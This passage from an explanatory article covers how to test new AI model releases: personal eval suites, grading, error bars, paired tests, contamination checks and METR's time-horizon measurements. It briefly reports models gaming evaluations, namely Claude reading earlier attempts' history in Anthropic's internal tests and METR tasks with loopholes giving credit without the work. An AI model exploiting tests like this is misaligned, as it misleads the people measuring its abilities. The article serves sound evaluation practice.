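That match broke down on 16 April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) ran a compressed 21-gigabyte version of the Alibaba model on his own computer and preferred its drawing to Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.7 got the bicycle frame wrong, and made a different mistake with it at its highest reasoning effort. He then tried a prompt he had kept in reserve, a flamingo on a unicycle, and again preferred Qwen's drawing, partly because of a comment in its code about the flamingo's sunglasses. Willison very much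 doubted that the laptop model was more powerful or useful than Opus 4.7, so anyone who relied on this test alone would probably have chosen the worse model.

### Choosing the tasks

A suite needs more items, and the best source is work the user has done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, such as bug reports and the checks a team already does by hand. That advice is for teams building their own agent, where early changes tend to have large effects. Two successive releases of a model may differ by less, so a suite for comparing them should eventually have 100 tasks or more.

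Tasks that the current model fails belong in the suite because they leave room for a new model to do better. But they can also create a false jump. Suppose a user's tasks range evenly from ones the model never solves to ones it always solves, and the user keeps only those it failed on the first try. Because of regression to the mean, the same model will solve about a third of them on a second try. A user who recorded the old model's score as zero could then see a new model score 33% even if it is no better. To avoid this, the user should choose the tasks first, then run the old model on them again and use only the results of that second run as its score.

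The suite also needs tasks of medium difficulty, because a task that both models always solve, or both never solve, doesn't show which is better. Luu looked at DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with about 100 tasks and four runs of each. The best models solved most tasks either every time or not at all, so the ranking depended on the few tasks in between, and swapping one of them could reverse the order of the top two models. For a personal suite, a reasonable mix is one quarter tasks that the current model nearly always solves, half that it sometimes solves and one quarter that it never solves. The easy tasks show whether a new model has got worse at something.

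The right answers should also vary, unlike those in the GPT-4 test that contained only prime numbers. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times. A model that searches for everything would do best on a suite containing only questions that need a search, so the team added questions that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A suite about finding bugs should include some programs without bugs.

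Before adding a task, someone should solve it to show that it is possible. Anthropic warns that if a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is usually broken. This doesn't apply to unsolved problems, like the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, but few people need those in a personal suite.

A small version of a large job is quicker to test, but it may favour a different model than the full job would. In one of Luu's benchmarks, models had to write a program that plays a board game, working from a single prompt, and Claude Opus did much better than GPT. When he tried to build a really strong player over a long series of instructions, GPT seemed to do better, because Opus kept inventing bad explanations for problems. A suite should include at least a few jobs at their real size, even if the tester can't run them often.

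Finally, the tasks should stay private so that they don't end up in models' training data. Willison's flamingo prompt stopped being useful as a private test once he published it. Sending a task to a company's model also reveals it to the company, so testers should use a service that promises not to train on customers' data.

### Writing the grading rule first

The tester should write down what counts as success before any model attempts the task. Otherwise, the tester can easily prefer one output and then find a reason for it. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently agree on whether an answer passes.

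This is harder for qualities such as "fun" or "well written", which people often judge by feel. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products with language models, 12 of whom described starting with informal "vibe checks". Some had made these more systematic. One person kept a list of what they had liked and disliked in earlier outputs and turned it into criteria. A designer working on a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, read each result aloud to ask whether it sounded like a real person, and marked it out of ten in a "gigantic spreadsheet". Her marks are still subjective, but she can apply the same questions to the next model.

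A bad grading rule can change a score by more than a new model release does. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader marked 96.12 wrong because the listed answer was 96.124991…, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and used a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

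Testers should read some of the outputs, both passes and failures, before they trust a score. If they find a fault in the grading rule, they should correct it, give the suite a new version number and regrade the saved outputs of every model. If they add or reword a task, they need to run the old models on it too, or leave it out when comparing scores across versions.

Graders should not know which model produced each output. A simple script can replace the models' names with random codes and shuffle the old and new outputs together. This prevents graders from favouring the new model just because of its label, though they may still recognise a model's style.

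Many testers save time by using another AI model as the judge, but AI judges have biases, such as preferring longer answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running statistical tests on AI judges' raw scores, even if the judge and human graders mostly agree. In simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was often highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". This is possible because a judge can be right about which answers are good and still give one model slightly too much credit every time.

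Arawjo proposes having people grade a random sample of the outputs and using their grades to correct the judge's scores. In the simplest case, if the judge rates the new model 0.3 points higher than people do, and rates the old model the same as people do, the tester subtracts 0.3 from the new model's average. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades and 50 items for this, so someone with only 40 tasks might as well grade everything by hand.

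### Running the suite

The tester should fix the harness, the tools and the limits on time and money before the first run, and save them with the tasks. Willison's archive shows how much results under the same model name can vary with the settings. In May 2025 Willison ran the pelican prompt on Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking mode on, which cost 4.6 cents and produced a "goofy but recognizable" pelican. With thinking off, the drawing cost less than a tenth of a cent, and the pelican was yellow and weirdly shaped.

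On the day of a release, the routine could look like this:

1. Run the old model again on every task, even if it has results from last month.
2. Run the new model with the same settings, and give both models at least three attempts at each task.
3. Start each attempt from a clean copy of the files. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts.
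4. Log every attempt, including crashes and those that ran out of money, with its full output, cost and duration.
5. Grade the shuffled outputs, and only then look at which model did better.

The log should contain the version name that the service reports, which may differ from the one the user meant to select. Max Bittker, who runs a start-up that builds AI training environments, told Luu that it is easy to be amazed by a new model and then realise, "Oops, I was still using the old model the whole time".

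Companies eventually withdraw their old models, so testers should run the tasks on any model they care about before it is withdrawn. They can also download an open-weight model, which stays available, and rerun it on every release day to check for hidden changes in the setup.

Testers can also check their procedure by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this a null test, because the true difference is zero. A tester runs the old model twice, labels the results as if they came from two models and puts them through the whole procedure. If the procedure often finds a "significant" difference, it is faulty.

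### How far off a score can be

Even a careful tester could have picked 40 other tasks, and the model would have scored differently on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from all the tasks that someone might have included. If a model succeeds at a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

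Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error. For a model that succeeds half the time, the margin is about ±15 percentage points with 40 tasks, ±10 with 100, and ±5 with 400.

The formula works badly for small suites and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves all 40 tasks, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. If it solves 39, the interval runs from 93% to 102%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method for suites with fewer than a few hundred items. Arawjo recommends the *Wilson interval*, which many free statistics programs can calculate. It gives 91% to 100% for 40 solved tasks and 87% to 99.6% for 39.

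Related tasks provide less information than independent ones. A model may get ten questions about the same spreadsheet all right or all wrong, so they can't count as ten separate tasks. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one from the simple formula.

For the same reason, running each task many times is no substitute for having more tasks. Repeats show only how often a model succeeds at the tasks the tester chose. The table uses an example from Miller in which success rates on individual tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

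| Design | Total attempts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, once each | 40 | ±15 points |
| 40 tasks, 4 times each | 160 | ±11 points |
| 40 tasks, 25 times each | 1,000 | ±9 points |
| 160 tasks, once each | 160 | ±8 points |

With 40 tasks, no number of repeats would reduce the margin of error below about ±9 points. Someone who ran 40 tasks four times and treated the results as 160 separate tasks would report ±8 when the real margin was ±11.

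Reducing the randomness in a model's answers doesn't solve the problem either. The model may then always succeed at a task it used to solve 60% of the time, and always fail at one it used to solve 40% of the time. If that happened to every task in this example, the margin would go back to ±15 points, and repeating the tasks could no longer reduce it.

Repeats are still worth paying for, because a single run can be misleading. Luu tested "caveman mode", which makes a coding agent write extremely briefly and supposedly saves money. After two runs of one task with GPT-5.5, it appeared to cut the average cost by 69%, from $40.38 to $12.45. After 50 runs, the saving was 26%. The speed of the code that GPT-5.5 wrote also varied between runs, with a standard deviation larger than the gap between the best and worst averages of all the GPT models and settings he had tried.

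If a user only cares about the tasks in the suite, such as a report they write every month, they only need to run those tasks repeatedly. Repeated runs also help a great deal when comparing two similar models, which tend to do badly on the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to 2 to 4 points.

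### Comparing two models task by task

Suppose an old and a new model each try the same 100 tasks once:

| | New model succeeds | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeds | 44 | 2 |
| Old model fails | 10 | 44 |

The old model scores 46% and the new one 54%. Each score has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so the difference looks like chance. A test that uses only the two totals gives a *p-value* of about 0.26, meaning that two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 26% of the time.

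But the models had the same result on 88 tasks, so only the other 12 can show which is better. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better on any of those 12 tasks, like a coin toss. The chance of 10 or more heads in 12 tosses is 79 in 4,096, or 1.9%. Doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is the exact version of *McNemar's test*, which Chandrahas (2026) uses in *evalci* when fewer than 25 tasks have different results. Arawjo recommends a slightly less strict version, which gives 0.02.

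| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |

By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. To reach that threshold, a new model has to solve at least six tasks that the old one failed, even if it fails none that the old one solved. A suite with only one task, such as drawing a pelican, always gives a p-value of 1, so it can't show a significant improvement.

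A p-value of 0.04 doesn't mean that the new model has a 96% chance of being better, because that chance also depends on how likely an improvement was before the test. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the improvement either. In the example, the best estimate is 8 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 15.

When each model attempts each task several times, the tester can subtract the old model's success rate on each task from the new model's. The standard error of the average improvement is then the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks, not runs.

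A small suite can easily miss a real improvement. Suppose a new release raises the true success rate from 50% to 60%. A tester needs nearly 400 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting this from the totals. A paired comparison needs about 155 if, in every hundred tasks, the new model solves 15 that the old one failed and fails five that the old one solved. With 40 tasks, the tester will most likely find no significant difference, and it would be wrong to report this as showing that the new model is no better.

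Testing many models makes false positives more likely. If a user checks ten releases, none of which is any better than the last, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 can be as high as 40%. The simplest correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Large benchmarks need a correction too. Chandrahas compared all 36 pairs of nine models using their published scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Some of those gaps may be significant when the models are compared question by question, which Chandrahas couldn't do because only the totals were public. Anyone who publishes results from their own suite can make that comparison possible by including the result for each task, under a code name if the task is private.

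### Did developers train on the pelican?

Willison's prompt is public, so people keep asking whether AI companies train their models on it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argued that a company that did so would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican, he would test it on other animals and vehicles, and a model trained on the prompt would do notably worse on those. An OpenAI employee also denied that the company worked on SVG art at all.

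In July 2026, Castillo ran that test for *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, combining eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, including Willison's. Seven models from different companies each drew every combination three times, producing 1,008 images. GPT-5.6 Luna then rated the animal, the vehicle and how well they fitted together, each from 1 to 5.

Pelicans ranked sixth among the eight animals and bicycles fifth among the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd out of 48. Since a pelican may be harder to draw than a cat, Castillo also adjusted for difficulty and looked for companies that did unusually well on pelicans, on bicycles or on the two together. Of the 21 comparisons, only one had a p-value below 0.05, with Gemini 3.5 Flash drawing bicycles 0.27 points better than expected (p = 0.022). Chance would produce about one such result in 21 comparisons, and this one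 is far from significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GLM-5.2 had the largest boost for the exact combination, at 0.35 points, but its p-value was 0.12.

Pelicans on bicycles were the only combination in which every image, 21 in total, faced right. However, 81% of all bicycle images and 78% of all pelican images also faced right, so the result may not be a sign of a memorised picture.

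Castillo found little evidence of cheating, but the test could have missed a modest amount of it. The intervals averaged about ±0.6 points because the budget of roughly $80 covered only three drawings of each combination per model. Castillo also didn't check whether the judge gave the same image the same score twice. A company that trained its model on SVG drawings in general would have improved on all 48 prompts and looked no different from one with a better model. The adjusted figures compare each company with the average of the seven, so if all seven had trained equally on the pelican, none would stand out. The pelican combination ranked only 42nd, which is some evidence against this, unless it is much harder to draw than the rest.

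Willison (2026) praised the work, called his own benchmark "deeply unscientific" and said he had only ever made random spot checks. Castillo's grid is a good example for anyone who suspects contamination in their own suite. They can write several close variations of a task and check whether models score suspiciously well on the original, though they will probably need more than three attempts at each.

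### Whose work the suite measures

A suite built from one person's work may rank models differently from a public benchmark, and both rankings can be right. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (*From Feelings to Metrics*, 2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people try models on their own prompts and judge the results informally. They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical, and 82% had vibe-tested models. When judging outputs, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the output fitted their way of working. Most (86%) had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

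The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. They concluded that people adapt both the prompts they test and the criteria they judge by. To see whether this changes the winner, they invented four users and had an AI model rewrite standard programming problems as each user might ask them. AI judges then chose between two models' answers according to what that user would care about. If only one answer was correct, it won automatically. This table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, on one set of problems:

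| Imagined user | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Prompt fitted to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

With the original prompts, GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained things like a tutor. The judges thought a beginner would prefer the explanations and an advanced developer the short solutions. The prompts in that column were the same for all four users, so the difference between 3% and 91% comes from the criteria. When the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 usually won. Neutral rewording made almost no difference, so the added information about the user seems to have mattered more than the change in wording.

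These percentages may not match what real people would choose, because Itzhak and colleagues wrote the descriptions of the four users themselves and AI models did most of the judging. Human graders agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but a small check on the fitted prompts was inconclusive. The effect was also much weaker between two Qwen models of different sizes. Still, the reversals are large enough to affect how people should build a suite for themselves.

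The prompts should be ones the user would really send, including the background they normally give. A user who normally explains what they are working on could choose the wrong model if they test with bare textbook questions. They should also record whether an answer is correct separately from whether they prefer it, because a new model may write more pleasant explanations without solving more tasks. Their standards may shift over time, so they should keep their old criteria and regrade the saved outputs whenever they adopt new criteria.

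A personal suite is therefore also weak evidence about what other people will experience. If a beginner and an advanced developer had each tested these two models on the original prompts and posted the result, they would have recommended different models. A reader would need to see their prompts and grading rules to know which recommendation to follow.

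## METR's task suite across model releases

METR has published results from a shared task suite since March 2025, which lets readers compare models without depending on one person's work. The results cover models as far back as OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. METR reports each result as a time horizon instead of a success rate so that it can put models with very different abilities on one scale. Readers often use that scale to judge whether a new release is a jump. But METR has had to change its tasks because they kept becoming too easy for the best models.

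### From success rates to a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One of the hardest, a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

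METR calculates a time horizon in five steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Three successes in 40, 60 and 90 minutes give (40 × 60 × 90)^(1/3) = 60 minutes.
2. The model attempts each task several times without human help, and a program grades the results.
3. METR fits a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task.
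4. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.
5. It plots the 50% horizons of the leading models against their release dates and calculates how quickly they double.

The curve has this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The value of p is 50% when t equals h, and 80% when (t / h)^β equals 1/4.

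Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of six lengths of task:

| Time a person needs | Successes in 10 attempts | Curve with h = 120 minutes, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 8 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 5 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 20% |

The curve fits these results well, so the model has a time horizon of two hours at 50% success and half an hour at 80%. METR found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. So a post that gives only the 50% figure describes tasks several times longer than those the model can do with 80% success.

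According to the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). It grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to well over an hour for the best models of early 2025.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone whose regular task is in the group it always failed could try repeatedly and honestly report that GPT-5 can't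 do two-hour tasks.

### Whose two hours?

The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average but were new to each project, which makes them more like new freelancers than established employees. METR tested how much this matters on a small set of its own software issues. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times did. At those ratios, a maintainer would finish a contractor's two-hour task in 7 to 24 minutes.

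METR's human times also have a selection problem. On the two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, and only the successes count towards a task's length. If the people who failed would have needed longer, the official times understate how hard the tasks are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Ignoring human failures therefore makes AI look less capable, which is the opposite of the effect that unreported AI failures have after a launch.

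The same analysis found that if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected if the error affects all tasks equally, because doubling every task's length would double every horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

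Equal multiples on the scale aren't equal improvements either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with the time a task takes people. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in a model could look like a jump because its horizon passed through the flat part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

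### Version 1.1

In late January 2026, METR replaced its suite with version 1.1 (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total to 228, and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others. Most of the tasks it removed or reworded had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model get credit without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

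METR then ran 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The others were no longer available, would have needed a different harness, or had never been close to the best. The table shows 50% horizons for five of the models that METR measured on both suites.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
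| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most version 1.1 estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but those for older models went down and those for newer models went up, so progress looked faster. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on version 1 and 59 times on version 1.1. The two models were released 21 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every five months on version 1 and every three and a half on version 1.1. Across all models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days on version 1 to 131 on version 1.1.

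METR considers the new suite better overall, but thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The two versions also measure slightly different things, so comparing scores across them can create an apparent jump. Opus 4.5's horizon looks 2.3 times as long as GPT-5's if its new figure of 320 minutes is compared with GPT-5's old figure of 138, but it is only 1.5 times as long when both models are measured on version 1.1.

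METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, so it ran five models on the old tasks in both the old and the new software. With the new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. But only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different success rates, and both did better in the old software. METR could therefore attribute most of the changes to the tasks and to chance.

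The confidence intervals are wide even on the new suite, at 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. The two models can be compared more precisely than the overlap suggests, because both attempted the same tasks, and unusually easy tasks would raise both horizons. For this reason, METR said in its 2025 paper that it was more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

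### When the hard tasks run out

Any fixed suite eventually reaches *saturation*, where the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores have little room to rise.

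When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. That is an enormous improvement even if the revision affected the score somewhat. A later model can add at most 2.4 percentage points, however much better it is. Models still had plenty of room to improve in mathematics, since a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had solved only 3% of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős.

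A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation shows up differently. Suppose a suite's longest tasks take eight hours and β is 1. If a model succeeds at half of those tasks, its horizon is eight hours. If it succeeds at more than half, the curve has to continue past the last task, and each extra success moves the estimate further:

| Successes on ten 8-hour tasks | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
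| 5 | 8 hours |
| 6 | 12 hours |
| 7 | 19 hours |
| 8 | 32 hours |
| 9 | 72 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in version 1.1 of METR's task suite. The longest tasks in that version take people about 30 hours, but there were few of them. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, and Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to 8 hours or 20. In March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and by April the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

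The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a post about version 1.1, noticed that this apparent acceleration depended on the success rate. At 80% success, Opus 4.6 was roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. If its 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than 12 hours, it would be two to three hours, well below the length of the longest tasks in the suite. The 80% figure was probably the better guide here to whether anything unusual had happened.

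Progress was rapid even when models stayed on the trend line. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made forecasts in January 2026 and soon judged them much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

By then METR was already describing version 1.1 as "nearly saturated" in its *Progress Report* (2026). In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could take a month off work to attempt one.

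### The November 2026 update

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results, which are that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

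The longer tasks address the shortage that made Opus 4.6 hard to measure. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so METR knows less precisely how long the tasks take. It is also still hard to say how much better GPT-6 Astra is than Opus 4.6, because a 40-hour week is eight times the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval but well below the top.

The published doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6, which sounds as if progress sped up between the two reports. METR's own figures from January 2026 suggest a different explanation:

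| Suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6 times |
| Version 1 | Since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 4.6 times |
| Version 1 | Since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 10 times |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7 times |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |

The original suite already gave a doubling time of 3.6 months for models released since 2024, and version 1.1 gave a shorter one. The seven-month figure is longer mainly because it includes the slower years before 2024. On both suites, horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, but the November figure isn't evidence of a further acceleration in 2026. It is longer than the 2.9 months METR calculated in January, though the two figures come from different suites and periods, so comparing them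 can't establish a slowdown either.

The update also covered work that a program can't grade. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. METR itself is less harsh, rating the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year before. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

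There are only a few of these tasks, and their results don't yet show a trend. Faisal quotes METR's Matt Putz telling MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The meaning of "borderline" will also shift if raters raise their standards.

### Minutes at OpenAI, hours on the chart

The day after METR's update, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam, an author and investor, used internal data from two AI companies. OpenAI had published its figures two days before the update, in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Google had released some with its Gemini 4 Argon model. At 80% success, Naam's extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one measured inside Google.

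Naam also compared the companies' figures with an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Faisal gives an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

OpenAI also reported a gap, according to Newsroom America, saying that its models do worse on the tasks employees give them than on METR's original suite. But Naam's ratios compare quantities that differ in several ways.

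Naam derived the longer horizons by converting the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, into a time horizon, not from METR measurements. The figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success looks too high even by METR's standards. If the 50% horizon is four to six times longer, as in METR's 2025 data, it would be 107 to 160 hours, or roughly three to four working weeks. On METR's new suite, the best models reached about one week. Part of the 133-fold gap therefore seems to come from the extrapolation, not from any difference between benchmarks and real work.

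The 33-fold figure is more plausible. Multiplying it by an internal horizon of 12 to 16 minutes gives 7 to 9 hours at 80% success, which implies about 26 to 53 hours at 50%. That range is compatible with METR's working week.

The two sides may also be measuring task times differently. METR's times come from people new to the project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's times reflect how long its employees would need on code they know, this difference in familiarity alone could shrink a 33-fold gap to between two and seven times. But METR's ratio comes from only a few issues, and nobody has measured it at OpenAI or Google.

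In his post, Naam responds to three criticisms: that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks might be impossible. Impossible tasks can greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of the tasks employees hand over can't be done, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. If its 80% horizon on possible tasks is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the logistic curve puts its 94% horizon at a twenty-fifth of its 50% horizon. Including the impossible tasks would therefore make the company's measured 80% horizon five times shorter, but would reduce the 50% horizon by only about a third.

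OpenAI's results on longer tasks fit this pattern but don't prove it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. That suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, about eight to ten times the 80% horizon of 12 to 16 minutes. In METR's data the ratio was only four to six. Success inside OpenAI therefore seems to depend less on a task's length and more on its type. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

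Real work is also harder to grade. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. A colleague can still reject code that passes every test. This is a real shortcoming of the agents, unlike the difference in clocks, and a benchmark with automatic grading will miss it.

Naam's claim about growth is harder to answer than his claim about size. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did. A constant difference, such as slower human timekeepers, wouldn't explain this, because it would cancel out of a growth rate. Employees may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hold down the success rate at every task length. Progress on benchmarks may also be carrying over to real work only slowly. OpenAI could find out by running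 successive models on a fixed set of its own past tasks.

The internal figures are more useful than METR's to a manager deciding what to delegate, because they come from real assignments. But they don't show that METR's measurements of its own tasks are wrong.

### Checking an anecdote against the record

Suppose a programmer posts that Opus 4.5 has finished a four-hour job that GPT-5 failed. On version 1.1, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes. With β = 1, the curve gives Opus 4.5 a 57% chance of success on a typical four-hour task and GPT-5 a 47% chance. This supports the programmer's impression that Opus 4.5 is better, but if each model tries once and their results are independent, 30% of users will see GPT-5 fail and Opus 4.5 succeed, and 20% will see the opposite.

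The record is most useful for checking claims about what earlier models could do and how fast they improved, as long as the work resembles METR's tasks. For example, o3 had a horizon of about two hours in 2025, so it is wrong to say that no model could do hour-long coding tasks before 2026. A claim that one release doubled the pace of progress is much harder to check, because a single horizon estimate can easily be off by a factor of two.

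People can't use METR's record to settle an argument in the week a model launches, because an evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR also warns that its list of models isn't complete, and in August 2026 it still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. To check a report about a skipped model, readers have to rely on METR's results for the models released before and after it.

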